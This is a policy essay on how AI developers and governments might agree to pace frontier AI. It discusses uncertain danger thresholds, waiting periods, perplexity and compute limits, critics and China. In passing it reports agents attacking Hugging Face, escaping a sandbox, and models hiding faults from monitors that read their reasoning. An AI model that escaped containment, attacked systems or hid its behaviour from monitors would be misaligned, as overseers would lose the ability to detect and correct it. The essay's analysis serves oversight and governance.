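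In September Amodei went further and called for slower progress. A pause had "made little sense" in 2023, he writes, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models couldn't yet deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically around the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

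His history supports the view that warning signs appear before serious harm. The evidence came with little damage, and it persuaded the head of a leading company to argue against going as fast as possible.

It also shows that the notice may leave little time to act. In June he feared the first government actions were at least a year behind the technology. By September he thought a catastrophic swarm of agents might be only 6 to 12 months away. If both judgments are right, the evidence that convinced him came later than governments needed it.

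Amodei also had a narrower reason than a lack of evidence for rejecting a pause in 2023: he thought researchers had nothing useful to study. That may be true of alignment, but other work did not require a model capable of deception. Governments could have used the time to set up a regulator, and companies could have secured their systems, work that Anthropic was still catching up on in late 2026.

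### What each side would accept as evidence

*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes one sceptic, Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, who said that escaping a sandbox was only part of what he would expect from an independent intelligence. The AI would also have to set its own goals and keep itself running, which "didn't happen at all". This standard is clear, but it is a poor trigger for action, because a system that sets its own goals and can sustain itself without people may already be beyond their control.

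Riemer and Peter would presumably be impressed by a model that improved itself without a new training run. But judging by Anthropic's figures, AI can accelerate research while people still start every run. Kapoor and Narayanan's position is easier to test. If governments and companies invested heavily in resilience and attackers still kept gaining on defenders, the case for restrictions would be stronger.

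Those who worry about the danger should also say what evidence would change their minds. Good news would do little to weaken Yudkowsky's view, because he expects a system to behave safely in every test until it is strong enough to win. A theory that let developers predict what a model will do might satisfy him, but no number of years without an incident would. Amodei's view is easier to check. If agents much more capable than those of July 2026 stay within their instructions through September 2027, his fear of a runaway swarm will look exaggerated, unless companies prevented one by taking his advice.

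LeCun's explanation of the attack suggests an experiment that could change minds on both sides. Independent security specialists would build a sandbox and declare it secure in advance, and a developer would then run its most capable agents inside. If the agents broke out, LeCun could no longer blame careless design. If they stayed in, and more capable successors did as well, people who fear a loss of control would have reason to think that containment can keep up with capability. The specialists would also have to ensure that any agents that escaped could reach only harmless systems.

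## Whether rivals can agree on a line that nobody can locate

Developers could all believe that advanced AI is dangerous and still fail to agree on where to stop. Governments have a similar problem with climate change, because nobody knows how much warming would set off an abrupt disaster, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. The economist Scott Barrett analyzed this problem in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (2013). If countries know the threshold, and crossing it would cost them far more than avoiding it, each wants to do its share as long as the others do theirs. This turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, which a treaty can solve by assuring each country that the rest will act. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, one country's effort hardly changes the chance of disaster. The countries then remain in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each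 is tempted to leave the work to the others.

### How an unknown threshold undoes cooperation

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea on groups of ten students in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Each player had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each, and could keep them or give them to the group. Every chip given paid €0.05 to each player, but if the group gave too few, each player lost €15. Players could propose a target and promise an amount beforehand, but neither was binding.

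In some groups, everyone knew the target was 150 chips. A fair share was 15 chips, which cost a player €6 and saved him from losing €15. In other groups, players knew only that the target lay between 100 and 200. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that success was "virtually assured" when players knew the target, even if they didn't know exactly how much they would lose by missing it, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the target.

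The payoffs explain why. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, giving one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which saves the giver €0.15 on average. The table gives the same calculation for narrower ranges.

| Range in which the target may lie | Average saving to the giver of one more chip | Average saving to the whole group |
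|---|---|---|
| 10 chips | €1.50 | €15.00 |
| 20 chips | €0.75 | €7.50 |
| 100 chips | €0.15 | €1.50 |

A €1 chip costs its giver €0.95, because €0.05 comes back. A selfish player will therefore give another chip only in the first row, although the group would gain from it in all three. Selfish players stop giving the extra chip once the range of possible targets is wider than about 16 chips, so they have to know the target to within about 5% either way.

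In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in which the threshold might lie, and found that people's behaviour also changed sharply at a certain width. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrower than this, but almost inevitably failed when it was wider. A modest improvement in the science would not have helped the failing groups unless it narrowed the range past that point.

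The same thing can happen to two AI developers. Suppose, as in the earlier example of two rivals, that each gains 1 by taking a step alone and loses 20 in a disaster. If the threshold is equally likely to be at any of the next ten levels, the first step has a 10% hazard, and each developer will stop if it trusts the other enough. If the range is 100 levels instead, the hazard is only 1%, and each will step whatever the other does. If they judge every step separately, they will take about 80 steps, with a total disaster risk of 80%, before the hazard is high enough that they would stop if they trusted each other.

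Nobody knows the dangerous level of any AI capability to within 5%, so this part of Barrett and Dannenberg's result suggests that an agreement on AI would be less likely to succeed. Other parts of the experiment fit AI less well. Countries' contributions to preventing climate change still add up when one country refuses to help. But if one AI developer crosses a threshold that would be catastrophic for everyone, the others' restraint may have achieved nothing.

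On the other hand, there are only a few frontier developers, so each has more influence than a student in a group of ten. They also make many decisions and can respond to one another, while the students gave their chips only once. Fudenberg and Koh found that the threat of a rival resuming the race can keep a developer from defecting.

The students also had no trouble counting chips. Developers would have to agree on what to count.

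### A line with its own penalty

An agreed line doesn't have to be at the actual threshold. A speed limit can be set at 50 km/h even though the speed at which a crash becomes fatal varies with the car, the road and the person hit. Drivers obey the limit partly because they know exactly what it is and what the police will do if they break it.

If two developers face a hazard of 1% and a loss of 20, taking the step alone is worth 0.79 on average, so neither stops. If a government fines any developer that crosses an agreed line, a fine of 1 is enough to stop both, because neither can gain more than 1 from the step. The government can set this fine without knowing where the danger begins, as long as it can estimate reasonably well how profitable the next model will be.

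The penalty solves the incentive problem but doesn't determine where the line should go. A line is useful only if developers can tell in advance whether a model will cross it, outsiders can check that nobody has, and it is far enough below the actual threshold to leave a safety margin. The table applies these three tests to five kinds of line.

| Kind of line | Can developers see it coming? | Can outsiders check it? | Is it low enough? |
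|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a capability test | Only roughly, before training | Yes, if they can test the model properly | Unknown, though the test can target a particular danger |
| Perplexity | Yes, from smaller models | Only with a common test text | Unknown, and it leaves out later training |
| Training compute | Yes | Largely, from chips and electricity | Less so as training methods improve |
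| Strength of safeguards | No, without an agreed standard of proof | Only by judgement | Yes, if the proof is sound |
| Rate of progress | Yes, for a fixed waiting period | Only with access inside the company | It slows models down without keeping them below any level |

A capability score is the measure most closely connected with harm, but testers can get very different scores from the same model, as they did with Astra on ARC-AGI-3. An agreement would have to specify the test, the tools and the token budget, and testers would have to keep improving the tools and raising the budget to match what users can do.

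Perplexity looks easier to standardise, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't currently verify OpenAI's figures. Mowshowitz argues that comparisons between companies can wait, because the change in perplexity from one model to the next within a company matters most at first. Tracking that change would be enough to reveal an acceleration, but a limit shared by all companies would require them to measure perplexity on the same scale.

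A limit would also give companies a reason to make their perplexity look high, whereas a company that publishes the figure to impress people wants it to be low. A company facing a limit could report results on unusually difficult text, or stop pretraining just short of the limit and make up the difference in later training.

Compute is the easiest of the five to check without trusting anybody, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that tracking both could do much to make an international authority workable. But a fixed cap becomes weaker every year as training methods improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, the same cap would allow nine times as much effective training after two years. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI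 could conceivably produce an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which would weaken the cap much faster.

A rule about safeguards is the only one that tightens automatically as models become more dangerous, because the developer has to show that its protections are good enough for the model it wants to build, wherever the threshold is. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies might carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

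Westover also criticises plans that only block the release of dangerous models. A thief could steal a new training method from a company that has released nothing dangerous. And developers who wait until they are near a dangerous threshold before trying to stop may find it harder than they expected, even if they know exactly where the threshold is.

These weaknesses don't all overlap, so developers could combine two kinds of line. Training runs above a compute limit would need permission, which would depend on capability tests and proof of safeguards. Regulators would still have to lower the limit as methods improved.

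### Why a speed limit needs less knowledge

A limit on the speed of progress gives people more time to notice and respond wherever the threshold lies, whereas a fixed line protects them only if it lies below the threshold. In the earlier example, a developer needed nine months to test its models and prepare safeguards. Hacking ability doubled every 4.7 months, so it grew 3.8-fold in that time. If progress were half as fast, it would grow only 1.9-fold, and the developer would need half as large a safety margin whether hacking became dangerous at 40 hours or at 400.

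To set the speed, people would need to know how quickly they can improve safeguards and how long they take to detect a problem. Those questions are hard, but developers can study them with existing models, which they can't use to observe the level at which a future model becomes catastrophic.

A waiting period is the simplest kind of speed limit. Amodei's version would stop developers from using a much more capable model to improve its successors until a set time had passed. It addresses the worry that each model will help build the next one faster. Suppose the first new generation takes six months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before it. Six generations would then take just under a year, and the sixth would take less than six days. The table adds a wait before each generation.

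| Wait before each generation | Time for six generations |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| 14 days | 15 months |
| 60 days | 24 months |
| 90 days | 30 months |

The wait matters little while each AI generation takes six months, but it matters a great deal once a generation takes a week. However good AI becomes at research, no generation can be shorter than the wait. Freedom Bunker, a news site, reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

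Under a speed limit, developers that keep going will still reach the threshold eventually, if there is one. The extra time helps only if they use it to improve safeguards, find warning signs or decide to stop.

It may also be too late for a speed limit. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, danger depends on how far the leading firm is beyond what safety work can handle. Suppose it is ahead by a year's progress at top speed, and safety work advances at half that speed. If the firm slows to the pace of safety work, the gap stays the same and the danger continues. If it stops, safety work catches up in two years. People who want developers to slow down therefore need some idea of whether today's models are already beyond what safety work can handle.

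There is no agreed way to set the speed of AI progress. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, hopes that monitoring and well-aligned AI systems can keep badly aligned ones under control, but he thinks developers will lose control on their current path. Mowshowitz notes in *Being Against Handoverism* that even the outcome Barak hopes for requires capping the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to choose or enforce the cap.

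### From asking for brakes to proposing limits

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that had 1,386 signatories by the end of the year. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down before they needed it, but didn't propose a line.

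The statement may still make an agreement easier. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Each signatory now knows that senior people at rival companies share the worry, and that those people know the same about them. This is useful if a developer will stop once it trusts its rivals enough. Leo Gao of OpenAI explained in his comment that it isn't sufficient, because no actor is willing to stop alone.

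Two more specific proposals came within hours of each other on 30 November. Altman and Brockman, writing for OpenAI, called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improved.

They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, measured mainly by perplexity, along with other tests. At the first threshold, the test would be monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. They chose this because models have become harder to monitor as their capabilities have grown. Today developers rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki suggests that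 developers shouldn't cross the first threshold until they have, for example, a successor to that method.

Monitoring is a sensible place to start, because better monitoring makes every later warning more likely to reach someone in time. A developer can also test it on existing models by training some to misbehave and measuring how often its monitors detect it. But a monitor that catches every fault researchers plant might miss one that a more capable model conceals.

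Amodei wants to give a qualified agency the legal power to set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that pass them without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication. He prefers this to caps on compute. He names CAISSI, which already works with Anthropic to evaluate its models, as a possible agency. Companies would also have to assess risks before each new frontier training run and submit to outside tests.

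His waiting period would last 60 to 90 days at first, and the agency could extend it substantially. Developers could use the new model for safety research during that time. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei may lengthen it, and that he thinks even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

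Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI passes beyond Anthropic's control after six more generations, the voluntary trial's 14-day waits would delay that by only 84 days. The waits that Amodei wants in law would delay it by 12 to 18 months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. The legally required waits might therefore provide roughly the time he hoped for, which the voluntary trial clearly wouldn't.

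Both totals are probably too high, because Häggström assumes that research stops during each wait. Developers could keep working with their older models. They might also release a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and claim that none was capable enough to need a wait. The agency would have to decide how large an improvement requires a wait, which brings back the problem of measuring capability.

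### Missing numbers and private measurements

Apart from the waiting period, neither proposal contains a number that could be used to check whether a developer had exceeded a limit. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date for one, and Amodei gave no values for his thresholds. OpenAI also hasn't said what perplexity would correspond to human intelligence, so the limits it defines relative to people have no unit of measurement.

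It may be better to leave the numbers open, because a value chosen in a hurry might be far too high, and companies would then treat it as permission. An agency with access to several companies' results could choose a better one. But a limit without a number is also easier for rivals to endorse because it doesn't yet require any of them to stop. Barrett and Dannenberg used their results to explain why countries agree on a climate goal and then act as if they were unaware of the danger.

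A more practical first step would be a provisional line just beyond the best existing model. Developers would agree that any model past the line needs a joint review, and they could move the line after each review. Nobody would have to claim that danger begins there. The line would be easy to locate, and it would be as low as possible without requiring developers to give up something they already have.

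Outsiders would still have to rely on companies for much of the evidence. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research during its 14-day wait. That distinction could be hard to draw even in good faith, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and better at research.

Mowshowitz doubts that governments can write reporting rules that a determined company couldn't game. In his response to Amodei's November essay, he says Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept another for its real decisions. He thinks required reports have some use, because companies have revealed embarrassing and alarming things in them, but he wants to know what would ensure that a company faces consequences for a bad report.

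Embedded evaluators are the best answer so far. If they could see which model ran each research job, they could use the company's computer logs to check whether it had waited 14 or 90 days. They couldn't settle every argument about whether a project was for safety, but a company would struggle to hide a large breach. Common test texts would similarly help check perplexity, and Microsoft has shown that one company can measure its model on another's text.

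The law can limit openness. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's recent sale of shares restricts what it can say until 14 December, and investors might sue over a figure left out of its prospectus. Competition law is another obstacle. Amodei acknowledges that companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

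### Incumbents and regulators

Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes this complaint about Amodei's proposal. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, he argues that only large laboratories can afford the lawyers such rules require, so they will write the rules and shut others out. Another critic there accused Anthropic of missing its training schedule and then asking lawmakers to make competitors wait for it to catch up.

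Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, and OpenAI made the same exception for less capable models in 2023. A small company could therefore build any model below the line. It would face the full requirements only when it approached the frontier, which is also when its models could become dangerous.

Whether a limit helps the leader depends on its form. A common capability limit reduces the leader's advantage by letting slower companies catch up while the leader waits. A freeze that stops every company where it is preserves the ranking. A waiting period falls in between, because it delays the leader but imposes the same wait on any rival that reaches a new frontier. Anyone worried about protecting incumbents has more reason to oppose the freeze than the common limit.

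Some evidence also supports the critics' suspicion of Anthropic. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI notes that its lobbyists have promoted only one bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the draft would also have kept the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Amodei now wants federal law to leave states free to go further. Bullock says he would be happy to be proved wrong, and suggests that someone write the bill described in the essay and ask Anthropic to endorse it.

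Le Pogam also objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. An agency with the power to stop any company's training could abuse that power, for example by delaying a company that had offended the president. An incompetent agency could also set a limit too high and give everybody false confidence.

OpenAI avoids giving regulators this power by leaving the government's role open, so it isn't clear who would stop a company that ignored the limit. Amodei says only legislation can ensure widespread compliance (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)). Legislators could reduce the risk of abuse by requiring the agency to publish its thresholds and reasons, apply the thresholds equally, and defend its decisions in court. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness,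 even if they followed the agency's rules.

Limits also delay benefits. If AI would save one person in 200 each year, as assumed earlier, a delay of 60 to 90 days would lead to the deaths of about 0.1% of people. The delay would save more lives than that only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Under Amodei's proposal, however, a new model that passed its safety tests could start helping doctors and scientists on the first day. The wait would apply only to using the model to build better AI, so the immediate loss would be much smaller.

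### The case for stopping altogether

Häggström, a critic of the race to superintelligence, compares developers to people driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who know the edge is close but not where it is. Amodei proposes slowing down, but Häggström thinks the only sensible response is to stop the car. He treats the uncertainty that Barrett found so damaging to cooperation as a reason for more caution, because a driver who doesn't know where the edge is can't choose a safe place to brake later.

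Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a version of this in September as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Common Dreams reports. The bill would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place, and permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says that nothing in Amodei's essay would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, though his comments don't go as far as the bill.

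A halt is easier to check than other lines, because developers can tell whether they have begun another large training run without forecasting a capability or arguing about safeguards. Inspectors could look for the chips and electricity such a run would use. The present level is also known to be survivable, apart from any delayed harm. As with Tsur and Zemel's underground reservoir, people who don't know where the danger begins can have good reason to stay where they are.

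The permanent ban would be harder to enforce than the pause. Models surpass people at some intellectual tasks but not at others, so a court would have to decide which abilities count. OpenAI argued in 2023 that preventing superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. The cost of building superintelligence falls each year, so inspectors would eventually have to watch many small projects instead of a few huge ones. Enforcement is therefore much more doubtful for a ban lasting decades than for a halt of a year or two, during which frontier training would still need enormous data centres.

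Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out in time if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everybody. If he would, the obstacle is enforcement, and if he wouldn't, fear of rivals isn't his decisive reason.

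Some people think a company should stop even if nobody else does, which they call SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). The writer Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have criticised his argument. Häggström supports SURA because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay doing so.

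If the threshold is the same for everyone, a leader that stops alone delays the danger by at most its lead, which is usually a few months between American companies. It also gives up its influence over what happens next. SURA therefore depends mostly on its second half. If a leading company gave up its business because it thought the next model might kill everyone, that would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay. Anthropic's offer in June to pause if others did was weaker evidence. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports that Gary Marcus called the offer "cost-free" and said the company was talking about an option it didn't plan to take.

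### China

Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. One waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. Six such periods would use up all of it if Chinese companies kept their present speed and American companies did no other research during them. The United States can therefore manage one short delay without China more easily than a series of them.

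However, Chinese companies might not keep up their present speed if American companies stopped releasing better models. They learn a good deal from those models, sometimes by distillation (training one model on another's answers). Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. Freedom Bunker reports that Chinese companies release new flagship models nearly every month, which shows that they can follow quickly but not whether they could lead.

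Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and limiting China's remote access to data centres, while seeking an agreement on safety. These aims partly conflict, because China has little reason to sign an agreement that would keep it permanently behind, and export controls may convince it that this is the agreement's purpose. But the United States could also offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, and a common capability limit would let China catch up to the line without overtaking anyone.

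The line that works best within one country may work poorly in an agreement between two. A regulator could check a waiting period by putting evaluators inside American companies, but neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to let the other's inspectors read the records of its leading laboratories. A perplexity limit would require the two countries to share test texts and trust each other's results. Some checks are easier when a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then test the model, but nobody can recall it after its release.

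Compute is the most promising basis for an international limit, since each side could count large data centres and estimate their electricity use without seeing any code. Inspectors would have more trouble telling what the computers were doing, because a data centre training a new model can look much like one serving customers. An agreement would have to either let inspectors examine how the chips were being used or limit the number of chips in each centre, which would also restrict some ordinary computing.

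In his comment on the employees' statement, Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that pacing works only if it is international and that a badly designed version could make things worse. One such version would bind the United States to a limit that China could secretly ignore. Another would have both governments wait for perfect verification while their companies carried on.

The United States and China have made a start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment almost always failed when the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, but two governments can exchange reports without knowing where the threshold is. If each learned of the other's near misses, they would have some shared evidence about where to set a limit and some practice in reporting honestly to each other.
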